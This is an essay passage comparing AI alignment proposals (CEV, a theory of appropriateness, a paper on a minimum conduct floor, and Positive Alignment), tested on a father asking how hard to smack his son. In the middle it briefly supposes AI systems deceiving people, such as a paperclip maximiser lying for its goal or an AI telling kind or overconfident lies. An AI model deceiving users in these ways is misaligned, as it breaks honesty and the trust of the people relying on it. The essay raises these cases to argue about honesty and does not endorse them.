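Several recent proposals don't ask an AI to work out what anyone would want after idealisation. To compare them, suppose a father asks an AI how hard he should smack his son for stealing. His attitude is common. *Position*, the 2026 paper arguing for fixed minimum requirements on an AI's conduct, cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent "discipline" in a given month and about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions.

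In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) would start from the standards of the people the AI works among. They reject the idea, which they associate with Yudkowsky, that a society's members share some deep and perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies work despite disagreements that no argument could remove, because people have ways of resolving and preventing conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. People behave differently with friends than at the office, and an AI that helps comedians should speak differently from one that serves customers. They think aiming for alignment may do more harm than good if it means that one group imposes its values on others.

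This isn't quite fair to CEV, which doesn't assume that people share an objective and leaves them alone where their wishes don't cohere. But Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness in an unusually relaxed way, by saying openly that standards of appropriateness are often arbitrary. People follow many of these standards because others did so before, and maintain them by showing approval and disapproval. If people roughly agree on how far to stand from a stranger, for example, nobody has to prove that the distance is the right one.

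The father's question shows the limits of this answer. Many communities consider smacking appropriate, and people in sixteenth-century Paris thought the same of burning cats. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour, but to call the behaviour bad we need some standard besides the community's approval. They emphasise that these norms often help people to live together and flourish. If we use flourishing as that standard, we have to decide whose flourishing counts, and neither the boy nor the cats can do much to punish people who ignore theirs.

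*Position* calls for an AI that solves the user's actual problem as competently as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Being lawful mainly means not undermining predictable rules that apply to everyone, for example by helping with bribery. The AI can refuse if it has no way of helping within these limits. Within them, it should adapt to different cultures and present a range of reasonable views, but it should not simply follow local custom.

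The paper defends the floor on the grounds that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are useful for almost any set of goals. It calls this "an objectivity of means, not of ends" and compares it to Rawls's primary goods, things like income and liberty that people have reason to want whatever else they want. CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, because it is based on what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. But if our idealised selves approved of kind lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell such lies, which the floor would forbid.

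This argument is much better at showing that an AI should know the truth than that it should always tell it. Clippy needs accurate beliefs too, but it will lie whenever a lie gets it more paperclips. *Position* itself observes that overconfidence in a treatment can help patients stick to it, and makes honesty a strict limit so that the AI won't deceive people for their own good. Perhaps never lying is more useful in the long run, because people will trust the AI. That would be a reason against most lies, but not against those nobody could ever detect. To forbid those as well, we need some other reason to care about honesty.

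The floor also doesn't settle how an AI should answer the father. An accurate and honest AI can tell him that smacking may harm his son, but smacking is probably legal where he lives. *Position* allows further limits on answers that are lawful but harmful, but doesn't derive them from its four requirements. Before the AI can refuse him, somebody has to decide how much a child's pain counts against a parent's wishes, which is a question about ends. *Position* concedes that its choice of external benchmarks belongs to a tradition, and replies that alignment researchers have already accepted this choice in practice. Their agreement makes the floor easier to adopt, but it isn't a reason for anyone outside the tradition to accept it.

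*Positive Alignment* argues for the more ambitious aim that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Unlike CEV, it does not assume that we can extrapolate flourishing to a coherent endpoint. It describes many people and communities continually revising their aims, and argues that they should decide what their AI systems pursue, with many centres of oversight and no single authority. It also leaves open whether a good life consists in pleasure, getting what you want, goods such as friendship, or using your human capacities well, and argues that a good system would take account of all four.

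*Positive Alignment* deals better than CEV does with the worry that an AI might choose on our behalf, because it distinguishes guidance a user has authorised from goals that experts impose on her. Someone who wants to stop gambling can ask the AI to remind her of that at midnight, and someone else can ask it only to follow instructions.

Developers still have to decide what to train for and how to measure it. *Positive Alignment* suggests checking whether users move from impulsive desires to reflective ones, and giving their long-term projects priority over impulsive requests. Carlsmith asked why Harriet's wish not to be cruel should override her cruelty, and this proposal needs an answer to the same question. Harriet can supply one by asking the AI for help, but the young man in the feud can also ask for help in becoming more ruthless. If the AI refuses him, it will be because its developers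 have put safety above his right to decide what flourishing means for him.

*Positive Alignment* rejects the view that an AI should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate, so an AI that follows the paper needn't give the father what he asks for. He may reply that he and his neighbours have thought carefully about how to raise children and have the right to decide for themselves. But his son belongs to the community too, and might describe a good childhood differently. If there are many centres of oversight, different people can decide whose description counts in different places, but someone in each place still has to decide whether to ask the son.
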